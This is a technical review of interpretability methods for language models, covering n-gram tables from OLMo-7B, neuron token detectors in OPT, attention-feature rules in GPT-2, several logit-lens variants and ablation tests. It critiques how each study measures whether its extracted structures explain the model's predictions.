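The trigram tables for OLMo's first attention block contain phrase templates. One head completes "for ... purposes", as in "for use purposes". Another adds a dash after "20" and "23", as in a date that begins with 2023. A third head's table contains phrases that start with "into account" or "into consideration", and a fourth, the head for mathematical writing, favours *s* after "Lemma let". These entries resemble the skip-trigrams that Elhage and colleagues found in their one-layer models, but OLMo-7B is a full-sized model with MLPs and normalisation.

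Chen and colleagues label only five of OLMo-7B's 32 MLPs and four of the 32 heads in its first attention block. They chose the labels by looking at what they call representative bigrams, and they don't give the share of each table that fits its label. We therefore can't tell how unusual MLP 3 is. "-ing" can follow thousands of verbs, so it might also rank highly in the tables of unlabeled MLPs.

A stricter test would need little computation, because the tables are already complete. A researcher could split the verbs in the vocabulary into two halves, choose a label for each MLP from one half, and count how often "-ing" comes first for the other half. Running the same count on all 32 MLPs would show whether the label distinguishes MLP 3 from the rest. Chen and colleagues instead checked their labels by removing the components, and the matching logits fell in every case, though by very different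 amounts.

### OLMo-7B over 555,000 training steps

The developers of OLMo released *checkpoints*, copies of the model's weights saved at intervals during training. Chen and colleagues extracted bigrams from checkpoints across 555,000 training steps, during which the model processed about 2.5 trillion tokens. They print the ten highest-ranked bigrams roughly every 100,000 steps. The ranks of five of them are below, with a dash where the bigram is outside the top ten:

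| Step | at least | make sure | &amp;amp | VENT thanks | iums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 100,000 | 2 | – | – | 5 | 6 |
| 200,000 | 1 | – | 3 | – | 6 |
| 300,000 | 2 | 10 | 1 | – | – |
| 400,000 | 4 | 9 | 1 | – | – |
| 555,000 | 8 | 5 | 1 | – | 10 |

The scores behind these ranks follow the same pattern. The score for "at least" rises very high early in training and then declines, while the score for "make sure" is still rising at the end. The entry ranked first at the end is part of the HTML code for an ampersand, in which *amp* almost always follows *&*. Its score rises gradually and then levels off.

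Chen and colleagues connect these curves to how many different tokens can come before or after each token. The two halves of the ampersand code rarely occur apart, so the model has one strong association to learn. Many words can follow *at*, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the association between *at* and *least* weakens as the model trains on more of these alternatives. Many words can follow *make* and many can precede *sure*, which may be why that pair takes longest.

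Attention heads or MLPs may have taken over the prediction of *least* after *at*. That would explain the decline of "at least" equally well, because these scores come only from the direct path. The table alone can't separate these explanations, but a researcher could by giving each checkpoint real sentences that contain *at* and recording the full model's probability for *least*.

The lists become much more readable during training. Before training, almost every entry is nonsense. After 100,000 steps, five of the ten still are, including "okerly" and "erna already". From 200,000 steps on, the only odd entry is "iums", the ending of words such as *stadiums*, and it is still tenth at the last checkpoint. Chen and colleagues write that random pairs such as "VENT thanks" disappear in the early steps, but this pair is fifth in their own list after 442 billion tokens. *VENT* may be so rare in the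 training text that its vector had hardly changed by then.

They also measure how quickly the table settles. For each checkpoint, they calculate the share of its top 1,000 bigrams that are also in the top 1,000 at the final step. This share keeps rising steadily long after step 50,000, although the training loss improves only slightly after that point. They conclude that bigrams can reveal changes that are not visible in the loss, and that this could help developers monitor expensive training runs.

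The weights clearly keep changing, but this measure may overstate how much of the change is progress. It uses the final table as the standard, so the share must reach 100% at the end, even if some of the final entries are fragments like "iums". Any model whose weights drifted steadily towards their final values would produce a similar curve. A second measure avoids this problem by using word frequencies from Dolma, OLMo's training corpus. It weights each bigram's probability by how often its first token occurs in the corpus, then adds up the results for 1,000 top bigrams. This total also grows during training, which is better evidence of learning, although the calculation now requires corpus data.

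### Neurons that detect tokens and n-grams

An MLP table combines the effects of thousands of neurons, the individual numbers between the MLP's two matrices. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined these neurons one at a time in OPT, a family of open models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. An active neuron adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. A researcher can therefore try to read both the condition that activates a neuron and the effect of the vector it adds.

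Voita and colleagues found the conditions by running the models on more than 5 million tokens from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit, mathematics problems and computer code. They call a neuron a *token detector* if it meets three requirements:

- At most five tokens account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.
- The neuron activates at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appears, whatever the context.
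- The tokens that pass this 95% test together account for at least 95% of its activations.

This test is stricter than labeling a neuron from the examples that activate it most strongly. A neuron that responds to *school* fails if it also responds to many unrelated words or if it responds to *school* only in some sentences.

The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million MLP neurons. Most respond to variants of one word, such as *school*, *School* and *schools*. Together, the detectors cover more than 10,000 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and those in each layer cover mostly different tokens from those in the layers below. Larger models have more token detectors, which occur mainly in the first half of the network, where many other neurons appear inactive. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of neurons did not activate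 on any of more than 20 million tokens, either because nothing can activate them or because their triggers are very rare.

Voita and colleagues read a neuron's effect by multiplying its vector by the unembedding matrix and looking at the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. For a neuron in layer 5 of the largest model that detects *weather*, the highest-scoring tokens include *patterns* and *conditions*, as in "weather patterns", and the lowest-scoring include *weather* itself. More than 80% of the token detectors have vectors that point away from the tokens that trigger them.

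The suppression makes sense because OPT uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The direct path therefore tends to give the current token a high score, and something has to cancel this to keep the model from repeating the token. Sharing the matrix also makes a bigram table less useful, since the direct path would mostly pair each token with itself. OLMo-7B and Llama-2-7B have separate matrices, and their tables contain real phrases.

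Voita and colleagues applied similar rules to trigrams, allowing up to 50 triggers per neuron. The number of trigrams with a dedicated neuron rises sharply at 30 billion parameters. These results are weaker because the rules as described set no minimum number of activations. A neuron that fired three times in 5 million tokens, each time on a trigram that occurred only once, would qualify. A detector for a rare word could also qualify, because a rare word appears in only a few trigrams.

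Voita and colleagues took all the counts from the same text they used to find the neurons, and they don't report testing the labels on new text. This is a small concern for common words, because a neuron that activated on 95% of several thousand occurrences of *school* will very probably do the same elsewhere. But the labels for rare words and trigrams could easily fail on new text.

The approach also depends on how a model is built. The 350-million-parameter OPT model has no dead neurons, and its neurons are not concentrated on a few triggers as they are in the other OPT models. It applies layer normalisation after each block, while the others apply it before. Llama-2 and OLMo-7B use smoother activation functions that rarely output exactly zero, so a researcher would first have to decide what counts as an active neuron.

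Some neurons have a clear role that no n-gram can express, so a table indexed only by tokens would omit them. Voita and colleagues found neurons whose activity depends on the token's position in the text and hardly at all on the words. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons divide all 2,048 positions among them.

### Rules for attention features

Attention heads are harder to label because their output depends on combinations of tokens. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from GPT-2 small using *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few *features*, which are directions from a large learned set. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Friedman and colleagues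 consider this method subjective and often incomplete, so they use explicit rules instead.

They used existing autoencoders with 24,576 features for the vectors that enter each attention block, and trained their own, with 2,048 features, on the output of every head. For an output feature with direction $u$, they compute two scores from the weights:

$$\text{value}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u, \qquad \text{attn}(q,k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k$$

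Here $d_k$ is the direction of an input feature at an earlier token (the *key*), and $d_q$ is the direction of one at the current token (the *query*). The value score measures how much feature $k$ activates the output feature when the head attends to it. The attention score measures how strongly $q$ makes the head attend to $k$. The two scores apply the OV and QK circuits of Elhage and colleagues to features instead of tokens. If both scores are positive, Friedman and colleagues write a skip-gram rule that the output feature should activate when $k$ occurs and $q$ follows.

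Each output feature has about 600 million possible pairs of input features. Keeping only the 100 keys with the highest value scores and, for each key, the 100 queries with the highest attention scores reduces this to 10,000 pairs. These are then ranked, either by multiplying the two scores or by estimating each pair's importance on a small set of texts.

One feature in the first layer activates on *then* when *If* came earlier, and a single rule, "If ... then", explains most of its behaviour. Its next key is *Both*, paired with the fragment "én" and with two entries that seem to stand for positions 69 and 81 in the text. Neither position could occur in the experiment, where every text was 64 tokens long. Another feature activates in many contexts about cars and needs a longer list of rules, with pairs such as *vehicle* and *cruise*, or *truck* and *seat*. The lists for both features mix obvious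 rules with entries that few people could interpret, and Friedman and colleagues don't count how many of each there are.

Friedman and colleagues did, however, test the rules on texts that they had not used to select them. They picked 100 features at random from each head to avoid cherry-picking. For each feature, they collected the texts that activated it most strongly and an equal number that didn't activate it. They held out some of each and tested how well the rules predicted which of these activated the feature. They report that about 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. Accuracy is lower in later layers, which also need more rules.

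This is the strongest test of readable labels among the three approaches, but its positive and negative texts are easy to tell apart. The positives are all extreme cases, and the negatives are random, so most negatives have nothing in common with the rule. The test rarely catches a rule that is too broad, because a random text is unlikely to contain both *If* and *then*. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that reducing activations to on or off loses information. A hundred rules are also a lot to read for one feature, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads with up to 2,048 features each.

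### When another word switches a rule off

Friedman and colleagues also found cases in which competition for attention switches off a skip-gram rule. One feature activates on *com* after "://", as at the end of a web address, but stays off if *twitter* also appears. *Twitter* has a higher attention score than "://" but a slightly negative value score, so it draws attention away from "://" without helping to activate the feature. For example, if the head could attend only to these two tokens, with scores of 2 for "://" and 3 for *twitter* before the softmax, "://" would get 27% of the attention instead of all of it.

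They call this an *absence rule*, because the feature activates only if *twitter* is absent. Someone who read only the texts that activate the feature most would see many web addresses but might not notice that none were Twitter's. According to the weights, most of the features they examined have at least one such potential distractor. In ordinary text, distractors appear in 5 to 25% of the examples that match a skip-gram rule.

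Friedman and colleagues tested whether distractors have the predicted effect by adding the distracting word one to four times at the beginning of texts that matched a first-layer rule. The average activation fell further with each copy. This is a good test because it changes something in the input that should matter, judging by the weights. A comparison with neutral words would make it more convincing, since any extra word takes some attention away from the key.

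They also found a few features that depend on how often a word occurs. One activates more strongly when *games* appears several times. A head can count occurrences by dividing its attention between the word and the start of the text. If each occurrence gets as much attention as the start, one occurrence receives half of the attention, two receive two thirds, and three receive three quarters. The head's output therefore grows with the count, and a rule that only checks whether *games* is present would not capture this.

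The trigram tables of Chen and colleagues miss distractors and counts too, because their entries have no place for other words in the text.

Friedman and colleagues' if-then rules predict when a particular feature will activate, but they don't formally describe how that feature affects the next token. A bigram or trigram table does predict the next token, but it covers only one path, and the rest of the model may change the final prediction.

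## Evidence from matching outputs: how much of the predictions is accounted for

One way to test a set of extracted paths is to run the model on some text, add up the logits from the paths and compare the total with the full model's logits. If the two agree, the paths account for the prediction numerically. The strength of this evidence depends on how agreement is measured and on whether the extraction already used the output it is supposed to reproduce.

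### The logit lens on two models

The logit lens applies the model's decoder to the residual stream $h_\ell$ after block $\ell$, giving $\text{Dec}(h_\ell)$, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. Chen and colleagues ran it on "new simple neural architecture, the Transformer". In GPT-2-large, which has 36 blocks, the top token after *neural* is at first *neural* itself. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so an early state still resembles the current token. From block 10 on, the top token is *network*, except for a stretch in the middle where it is *system*. The prediction seems to form gradually.

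In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the same method gives "Supporters" at all eight positions for the first 20 blocks, and sensible tokens appear only in the last two. GPT-Neo does predict *network* after *neural*, so the method is failing to decode the earlier states. Training fits the decoder to the final state, so it may not decode earlier ones correctly.

### Why the first-order jet lens looks better

Chen and colleagues generalise the logit lens in two ways. Their *iterative jet lens* keeps $h_\ell$ as the only centre but uses a jet of order 1 or higher. Their *joint jet lens* uses each block's output as a separate centre and takes a weighted sum of the results.

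On GPT-Neo, the first-order iterative lens is far more readable than the logit lens. It gives *former* after *Trans* and *network* after *neural* at every block. Chen and colleagues suggest that higher-order lenses trace the indirect effects of early blocks on the logits.

There is a simpler explanation. A first-order jet uses its variate as well as its centre, and the variate here is $h_L$, the model's final state. If the final normalisation only divides a vector by its root mean square, the first-order lens works out as

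$$\frac{1}{r_\ell}\,U\big(h_L + (1 - c)\,h_\ell\big), \qquad c = \frac{h_\ell \cdot h_L}{\|h_\ell\|^2}$$

where $r_\ell$ is the root mean square of $h_\ell$. The final state appears in the formula for every block.

Suppose a model has two dimensions and two tokens, and the numbers in the normalised vector are the logits for *port* and *former*, in that order. Let $h_1$ be (1, 1) and let the final state be (1, 7), which normalises to (0.2, 1.4) and favours *former*. The logit lens at block 1 gives (1, 1), a tie. In the first-order lens, $c$ is 4, so the result is $(1, 7) - 3 \times (1, 1) = (-2, 4)$. This strongly favours *former*, although $h_1$ contains no information about which token comes next.

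The appearance of *former* at block 1 is therefore not evidence that GPT-Neo's prediction was already fixed by then. Higher orders do not always help either. Chen and colleagues left out the second-order iterative lens for GPT-2-large because its similarity to the model's output was low.

### Cosine similarity and its blind spots

Chen and colleagues measure agreement by *cosine similarity*. For the model's logits $m$ and the expansion's logits $e$, it is

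$$\cos(e, m) = \frac{e \cdot m}{\|e\|\,\|m\|}$$

which equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. They prefer it to the length of the difference $m - e$, because that length varies with the input and with the scale of the model's activations. Over 100 sentences, the average similarities for GPT-2, GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-2.7B mostly lie between 0.85 and 1. They conclude that the extracted components capture most of the behaviour on many inputs.

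Their own tables for the eight-token phrase give reason for caution. For each joint lens, they print the model's top token and the expansion's top token at every position, so a reader can count the matches:

| Model | Order | Cosine similarity | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 1.000 | 5 of 8 |
| GPT-2 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 of 8 |
| GPT-2-large | 0 | 0.980 | 4 of 8 |
| GPT-2-large | 1 | 0.994 | 6 of 8 |
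| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0 | 0.977 | 2 of 8 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 1 | 0.993 | 8 of 8 |

The top tokens agree at two of the eight positions when the cosine similarity is 0.977, and at all eight when it is 0.993. The first-order expansion of GPT-2 has a cosine similarity of 1.000 to three decimals, but its top token differs from GPT-2's at seven of the eight positions. After *new*, for example, GPT-2 predicts a comma and the expansion predicts "akings". One phrase isn't enough to establish how often this happens, but it shows that the cosine similarity can be near 1 even when almost all the predictions differ.

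Part of the reason is that softmax and cosine similarity respond to different changes in the logits. For example, if the model gives *former*, *port* and *late* logits of 3, 2 and 0, and an expansion reverses the order with 0, 2 and 3, the cosine similarity is suitably low, at 0.31. Subtracting 100 from all six logits changes neither set of probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But the cosine similarity rises to 0.9997, even though the expansion still ranks the tokens in reverse. An expansion that gave every token the same negative logit, and so made no prediction, would score 0.9999 against the model's shifted logits. A similar offset, shared by the whole vocabulary, may well explain the perfect scores for GPT-2.

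Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, although scale affects the predicted probabilities. Doubling the logits 3, 2 and 0 leaves the cosine similarity at 1 but raises the probability of *former* from 0.71 to 0.88. The measure also covers all 50,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary, most of which have a negligible chance of coming next, so errors in the few likely tokens can have little effect on the result.

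Subtracting each vector's average before computing the cosine would remove the offset problem, and the similarity in the example would become −0.93. Comparing the probabilities directly would be better still, for example with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i / q_i)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the two sets of probabilities. This standard measure is 0 when the two sets are identical, and about 2.0 for the reversed expansion whatever the offset.

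For the joint lenses in the table, a good match is also partly a result of fitting, because Chen and colleagues used gradient descent to choose the jet weights that bring the expansion closest to the model's output on that sentence. The first-order versions also include the final state in their formula. The zeroth-order versions don't, so they are the fairer test of whether the blocks' separate outputs add up to the prediction. On this phrase, they match the model's top token at two to five positions.

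### An exact linear map for one input

In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) matches a model's output almost perfectly by recording the attention weights, activation functions and normalisation from one run and holding them constant. Elhage and colleagues had already done this for attention weights.

This works because each of these operations has the form $A(x)\,x$, the input multiplied by a factor that depends on the input. The Swish activation function, for example, is $x$ times $\text{sigmoid}(x)$ in its simplest version. At $x = 2$ the sigmoid is 0.881, so the output is 1.762. With the sigmoid held at 0.881, the function becomes the straight line $0.881x$, which gives the same output at 2. Multiplying the ordinary derivative by 2 would give 2.18 instead, because the derivative, 1.091 at this point, also counts the change in the sigmoid.

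Holding every such factor constant makes the whole model linear for that input. The final output vector is then

$$y^* = \sum_{i} J_i^{+}(x^*)\, x_i^*$$

where $x_i^*$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $J_i^{+}$ is a matrix that Golden calls the *detached Jacobian*. He tested the equation on open models up to Qwen 3 14B. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the reconstruction error was less than $10^{-13}$ of the length of the output, about as close as 64-bit arithmetic allows. Computing the matrices for a prompt of eight tokens took 10 to 20 seconds on one graphics processor.

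Golden then decomposes each matrix into directions, a few of which dominate. In Llama 3.2 3B, the dominant output directions correspond to possible next tokens such as *most* and *first*. The dominant input directions correspond to prompt words such as *bridge* and *Marin*, along with other words that have no clear relation to the prompt.

The matrices hold for one input only. At $x = -2$, the frozen line gives −1.76, but Swish gives −0.24. Golden reports that the reconstruction fails even for nearby inputs, and that every sequence needs new matrices. Someone who replaced *Marin* with *Brooklyn* could not use the old matrices to predict the new output. The matrices also don't show why an attention head attended to *Marin*, because they contain the attention weights as fixed numbers.

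The tiny error also does not show that this is the right decomposition, because others are just as exact. For example, setting the first token's matrix to $y^* x_1^{*\top} / \|x_1^*\|^2$ and all the others to zero reproduces the output perfectly, but attributes all of it to the first token. Golden's matrices deserve more attention than these because they come from the model's own operations, not because they match the output.

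### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, go the other way and look for one matrix per layer that serves for all inputs. They start from an ordinary Jacobian, which gives the effect of a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ on the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. They then average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

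$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

The *Jacobian lens* multiplies $h_\ell$ by this matrix before it applies the final normalisation and the unembedding. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last few layers. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens often gives readable tokens where the logit lens doesn't, although its output is also mostly noise in the first third of the model.

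This lens is useful largely because its readings differ from the next token. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of *crookedly*, the top token was *orange* in a range of layers, then *edly*, the rest of the word, in the last layers. When they told the model to work out $3^2 - 2$ during the same copying task, *nine* appeared first and *seven* in later layers.

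A lens that matches the output better would not have shown this. The *tuned lens*, an older method, trains a linear map for each layer so that the decoded result matches the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the final output early and leave out intermediate steps. The first-order jet lens has a similar defect, because its formula includes the final state. High agreement with the final prediction can therefore be a bad sign when the goal is to find out what an early layer contains.

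They also found that a component can account for little of the variance and still have a large effect on the output. They took the vectors that stand for concepts such as *soccer* and split each into a part built from 16 Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of a sport, or of an item from another category, and replaced one part of that concept's vector with the same part of another's before the model answered. Swapping the first part put the new item among the top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%. Similarly, a path that contributes little to the total may still determine a particular kind of output, and a path that contributes a lot may be irrelevant to it.

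### N-gram rules as a summary of behaviour

The lenses all require access to the model's internal state. Other researchers compare the model's predictions with those of n-grams, without examining its internals. Their results bear on three easily confused claims: that a transformer *can represent* an n-gram model, that its outputs *resemble* n-gram predictions, and that it *computes* n-grams internally. The first two can both be true of a trained model that does not compute n-grams internally.

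*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measures how often a model's predictions match those of rules built from n-gram statistics of its training text. Each rule predicts the next token from part of the context. An earlier system, infini-gram, uses a single rule, which bases its prediction on what follows the longest stretch of the current context that occurs in the training text. Nguyen's rules use shorter contexts but combine the statistics in more elaborate ways. The largest sets of rules agreed with the model's top prediction 79% of the time on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and 68% on Wikipedia.

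These figures are high for rules that anyone can read, but they are hard to interpret for several reasons. One is that much of any text is easy to predict. For example, almost any method will predict *time* after "once upon a". If 60% of the positions in the stories were this easy, the rules could reach 79% by matching the model at fewer than half of the rest.

The choice of rule is another limitation. Different rules give different predictions for the same context, so a set of rules makes a definite prediction only once one rule is selected. If the model's own output is used to find the closest rule, adding rules can only improve the fit, much as adding weights does in the joint jet lens. Nguyen finds that agreement rises substantially as the sets become larger and more varied. To predict a model's behaviour in advance, an auditor would also need a way to choose the rule without seeing the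 model's output.

Agreement on the top token also does not measure the rest of the distribution. If *least* is the top token for both, a rule that gives it a probability of 0.4 counts as agreeing with a model that gives it 0.99, although sampling from the rule would produce a different token 60% of the time, compared with 1% for the model.

### What a transformer can represent

On the first claim, Svete and Cotterell (2024) proved in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* that for any n-gram model, some transformer gives exactly the same probabilities. The proof applies to *hard* attention, in which a head selects positions outright, and to *sparse* attention, in which it can give some positions a weight of exactly zero.

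The heads need this ability because an n-gram model uses only the last n minus 1 tokens. The usual softmax gives every position a positive weight, so it can't exclude any position completely. For two positions with scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, while *sparsemax*, the function used in the sparse version, gives 1 and 0. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't cover softmax attention, and suggests that being able to give irrelevant tokens no attention could be an advantage.

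In practice the gap may be small. If the relevant position's attention score is 20 higher than another's, softmax gives the other position about two billionths as much weight. A softmax transformer can therefore come very close to an n-gram model over texts of ordinary length, even if it never matches one exactly.

The more important limit is that the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. Svete and Cotterell describe it as a lower bound on what the architecture can represent. Training might never reach those weights, and a model that could store a trigram table exactly may store something quite different. The result removes one objection to looking for n-grams in transformers, which is that the architecture cannot represent them.

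### N-grams counted in the prompt

An n-gram prediction can come from the prompt instead of a table in the weights. An induction head copies what followed earlier occurrences of the current token, so in effect it counts bigrams in the prompt. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) worked out what such a circuit computes when the context is longer than one token.

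They trained small transformers on sequences from random *Markov chains* of order $k$, in which the probability of each token depends only on the $k$ tokens before it. Every sequence used new probabilities, so a model could not memorise them and had to estimate them from the sequence. Pure counting works badly here because a context of several tokens may have occurred once or never, and counting gives a probability of zero to any token that has not yet followed it.

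D'Angelo and colleagues constructed a two-layer circuit that avoids this. In the first layer, $k$ heads copy the previous $k$ tokens to each position. In the second, one head compares the current context with every earlier one and attends more to those that match in more places. If all places have equal weight, an earlier context that matches in $j$ places is weighted in proportion to $e^{\beta j}$, where $\beta$ depends on the scale of the attention weights.

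Suppose $k$ is 2 and the sequence so far is A B C B A B. The current context is "A B", and four earlier contexts have a known continuation:

| Earlier context | Places that match | Next token | Weight if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B | 2 | C | 54.6 |
| B C | 0 | B | 1 |
| C B | 1 | A | 7.4 |
| B A | 0 | B | 1 |

Strict counting uses only the exact match and gives C a probability of 1. The circuit divides each weight by the total of 64, which gives probabilities of 0.85 for C, 0.12 for A and 0.03 for B. As $\beta$ grows, these probabilities approach those from strict counting. N-gram models have long used a similar remedy, *Jelinek–Mercer smoothing*, which mixes estimates from long and short contexts.

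A marker at the start of the sequence adds a second kind of smoothing. Attention to the marker contributes the same amount to every token, as if each had occurred a little more often. If the marker has a weight of 10 in the example, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.14 and 0.07. D'Angelo and colleagues report that trained transformers, including standard ones, develop the predicted attention patterns and use whichever kind of smoothing is available. The transformers match or outperform classical count-based methods in settings where these kinds of smoothing are appropriate.

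In this case the outputs match and a mechanism explains the match, though only on artificial sequences. The circuit would give C a different probability after "A B" in the next sequence, so a fixed table of trigrams extracted from the weights could not include that probability. Some of the agreement Nguyen found between language models and n-gram rules could in principle come from circuits that calculate probabilities from the prompt rather than from stored associations.

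### Why training produces n-gram statistics

Training itself gives a reason to expect bigrams in a language model. Let $W_{ba}$ be the amount that the direct path adds to the logit of token $b$ when the current token is $a$. If training could adjust this number by itself, the derivative of the total loss over a text would be

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Loss}}{\partial W_{ba}} = \sum_{i:\,t_i = a} P_i(b) - N(a,b)$$

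where $P_i(b)$ is the full model's probability for $b$ at position $i$, and $N(a,b)$ is how often $b$ actually follows $a$. The sum is the number of times that the model expects $b$ after $a$. Training raises the entry when this number is too low and lowers it when it is too high.

The small corpus from the bigram table in the introduction has 16 different words, and *at* occurs four times. An untrained model gives every word a probability of about 1/16, so the expected count of "at least" is about 4 × 1/16 = 0.25. The actual count is 2, so the first step of training raises the entry for "at least" in proportion to the difference, 1.75. "At tea" never occurs, so its entry falls in proportion to 0.25. The first update is therefore close to a table of bigram counts with a small constant subtracted from each row. In a real model, the update only approximates this, because the direct path compresses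 the table into two shared matrices and normalisation comes in between.

The model learns longer patterns more slowly at first. To learn from an earlier token, it needs an attention head that attends to that token, and before training a head spreads its attention almost evenly. At the hundredth position, each token gets about 1% of the head's attention, which shrinks the gradient for anything the head could learn from that token about a hundredfold. Once the direct path has the bigram frequencies right, the derivative above is zero, and the loss can fall further only through components that use more context. Chen and colleagues cite a related study, *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose and colleagues, 2024), which used a Taylor expansion of the loss to examine what networks tend to learn.

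The same equation shows that a model's outputs can match bigram statistics on average even if the model doesn't predict like a bigram model. The derivative is zero whenever the model's *average* probability for *least* after *at* equals the frequency in the text. A bigram table meets this condition by giving *least* a probability of 0.5 every time. A model that uses the whole sentence can also meet it, by giving *least* a probability of 0.98 in the two places where it does follow *at* and 0.02 in the two where it doesn't.

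The equation also constrains the sum of all the paths but doesn't determine the direct path's share. If attention heads learn to predict *least* in the right contexts while the direct path still promotes it after every "at", the total becomes too high and training lowers the table's entry. This may be why the score for "at least" declined in OLMo-7B.

### What the bigram tables leave out

Chen and colleagues expect large remainders for their n-gram tables but don't report their size. The similarities of 0.85 to 1 come from the lenses, whose centres are states from a full run of the model. Those states already include the effects of attention, so the similarities are not evidence that a bigram table computed from single embeddings predicts anything.

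Measuring how much of the model's predictions the extracted table accounts for would take little compute. A researcher could run OLMo-7B on text it was not trained on and compare the losses of the full model, the extracted table and a bigram table counted from the training corpus. If the extracted table did no better than single-token frequencies, it would account for almost none of the model's predictive ability. If it came close to the corpus table, it would capture most of what a bigram table can contribute.

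Even with that number, much would remain unexplained. The remainder contains everything that depends on context, including induction, agreement between distant words, facts about the subject of the sentence, and the effect of instructions. It may also contain corrections to the table itself. Suppose the direct path adds 2 to the logit of *least* after *at*. If the other components add nothing for this token, its final logit rises by 2. If they subtract 2, the entry has no net effect, as happens when OPT's neurons cancel the direct path's tendency to repeat the current token. The table is identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires changing the component and checking whether the prediction changes.

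## Evidence from removal experiments: do extracted structures do causal work?

An extracted table looks the same whether or not the rest of the model cancels its effect, so researchers remove (ablate) components to see whether the predictions change. Ablating a component tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, and ablating everything else tests whether it is sufficient. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, point out that a component can pass either test and fail the other. If two components can each produce the behaviour alone, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. If a component performs only one of several required steps, it is necessary but not sufficient.

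### Removing labelled MLPs and heads

Chen and colleagues removed the MLPs and attention heads they had labelled from their n-gram tables, one at a time. Each time, they measured the change in the logit of a token that the label predicts:

| Model | Component removed | Token measured | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | MLP 1 | -ly | −4.19 |
| OLMo-7B | MLP 1 | else | −3.35 |
| OLMo-7B | MLP 3 | -ing | −0.58 |
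| OLMo-7B | MLP 9 | -'t | −9.73 |
| OLMo-7B | MLP 17 | than | −4.26 |
| OLMo-7B | MLP 19 | -s | −7.42 |
| Llama-2-7B | MLP 6 | -ing | −14.61 |
| Llama-2-7B | MLP 7 | -es | −3.55 |
| Llama-2-7B | MLP 18 | -ing | −9.69 |
| Llama-2-7B | MLP 18 | -ity | −11.93 |
| Llama-2-7B | MLP 19 | -ly | −9.14 |
| OLMo-7B | Head 2 | *s* after "Lemma let" | −0.1570 |
| OLMo-7B | Head 16 | *purposes* after "for use" | −0.0019 |
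| OLMo-7B | Head 26 | a dash after "20 23" | −0.0093 |
| OLMo-7B | Head 30 | *possible* after "into account" | −0.0001 |

All 15 logits fell, but the drops for the heads were tiny. If no other logit changed, removing head 30 would lower a probability of 50% to 49.9975%. Removing MLP 6 from Llama-2-7B would make "-ing" about 2.2 million times less likely relative to every other token. The gap is partly due to size, since an MLP in these models has more than 60 times as many weights as a head.

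Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effects vary so much. The first is *overdetermination*, where several components can each produce the same prediction on their own, so removing one changes little. The second is that they extracted only some of the paths. The trigram tables cover the route from the embeddings through one head to the unembedding, but not routes that continue through an MLP.

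The second reason applies only when the routes left out of the table counteract the head's direct effect. Removing a head blocks every route through it, so a large direct effect would otherwise show up in the result. A simpler explanation is that some of these heads add almost nothing to the residual stream on these phrases. Their tables would not show this, because normalisation discards the size of a component's output.

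### What a drop in one logit can't establish

The experiment measures one raw logit, but softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits. If removing MLP 6 lowered every logit in the vocabulary by 14.61, the probability of "-ing" wouldn't change. To rule this out, a researcher would need to compare the drop for "-ing" with the drops for other tokens in the same run.

Chen and colleagues also do not report controls such as removing randomly chosen components or measuring n-grams unrelated to the label. These controls matter because all of a trained model's blocks have learned to make likely tokens more likely, so damage almost anywhere could lower the logit of a sensible continuation. If removing any of Llama-2-7B's 32 MLPs lowered the logit of "-ing" by around 10, the results for MLPs 6 and 18 would not be evidence for their labels.

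The consistent direction of the changes is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If each removal were equally likely to raise or lower a logit, the chance of 15 independent drops would be about 1 in 33,000. The chance is higher if damage usually lowers these logits. For the four heads, the chance of four drops is 1 in 16 even if rises and drops are equally likely.

The controls would be easy to run. A researcher could remove each of the nine labelled MLPs in turn and measure the effect on the favoured tokens of all the labelled MLPs in that model, not only the removed one. If the labels are right, removing MLP 9 from OLMo-7B should lower "-'t" much more than it lowers "than", and removing MLP 17 should do the reverse. Comparing tokens within one run would also control for any shift shared by the whole vocabulary.

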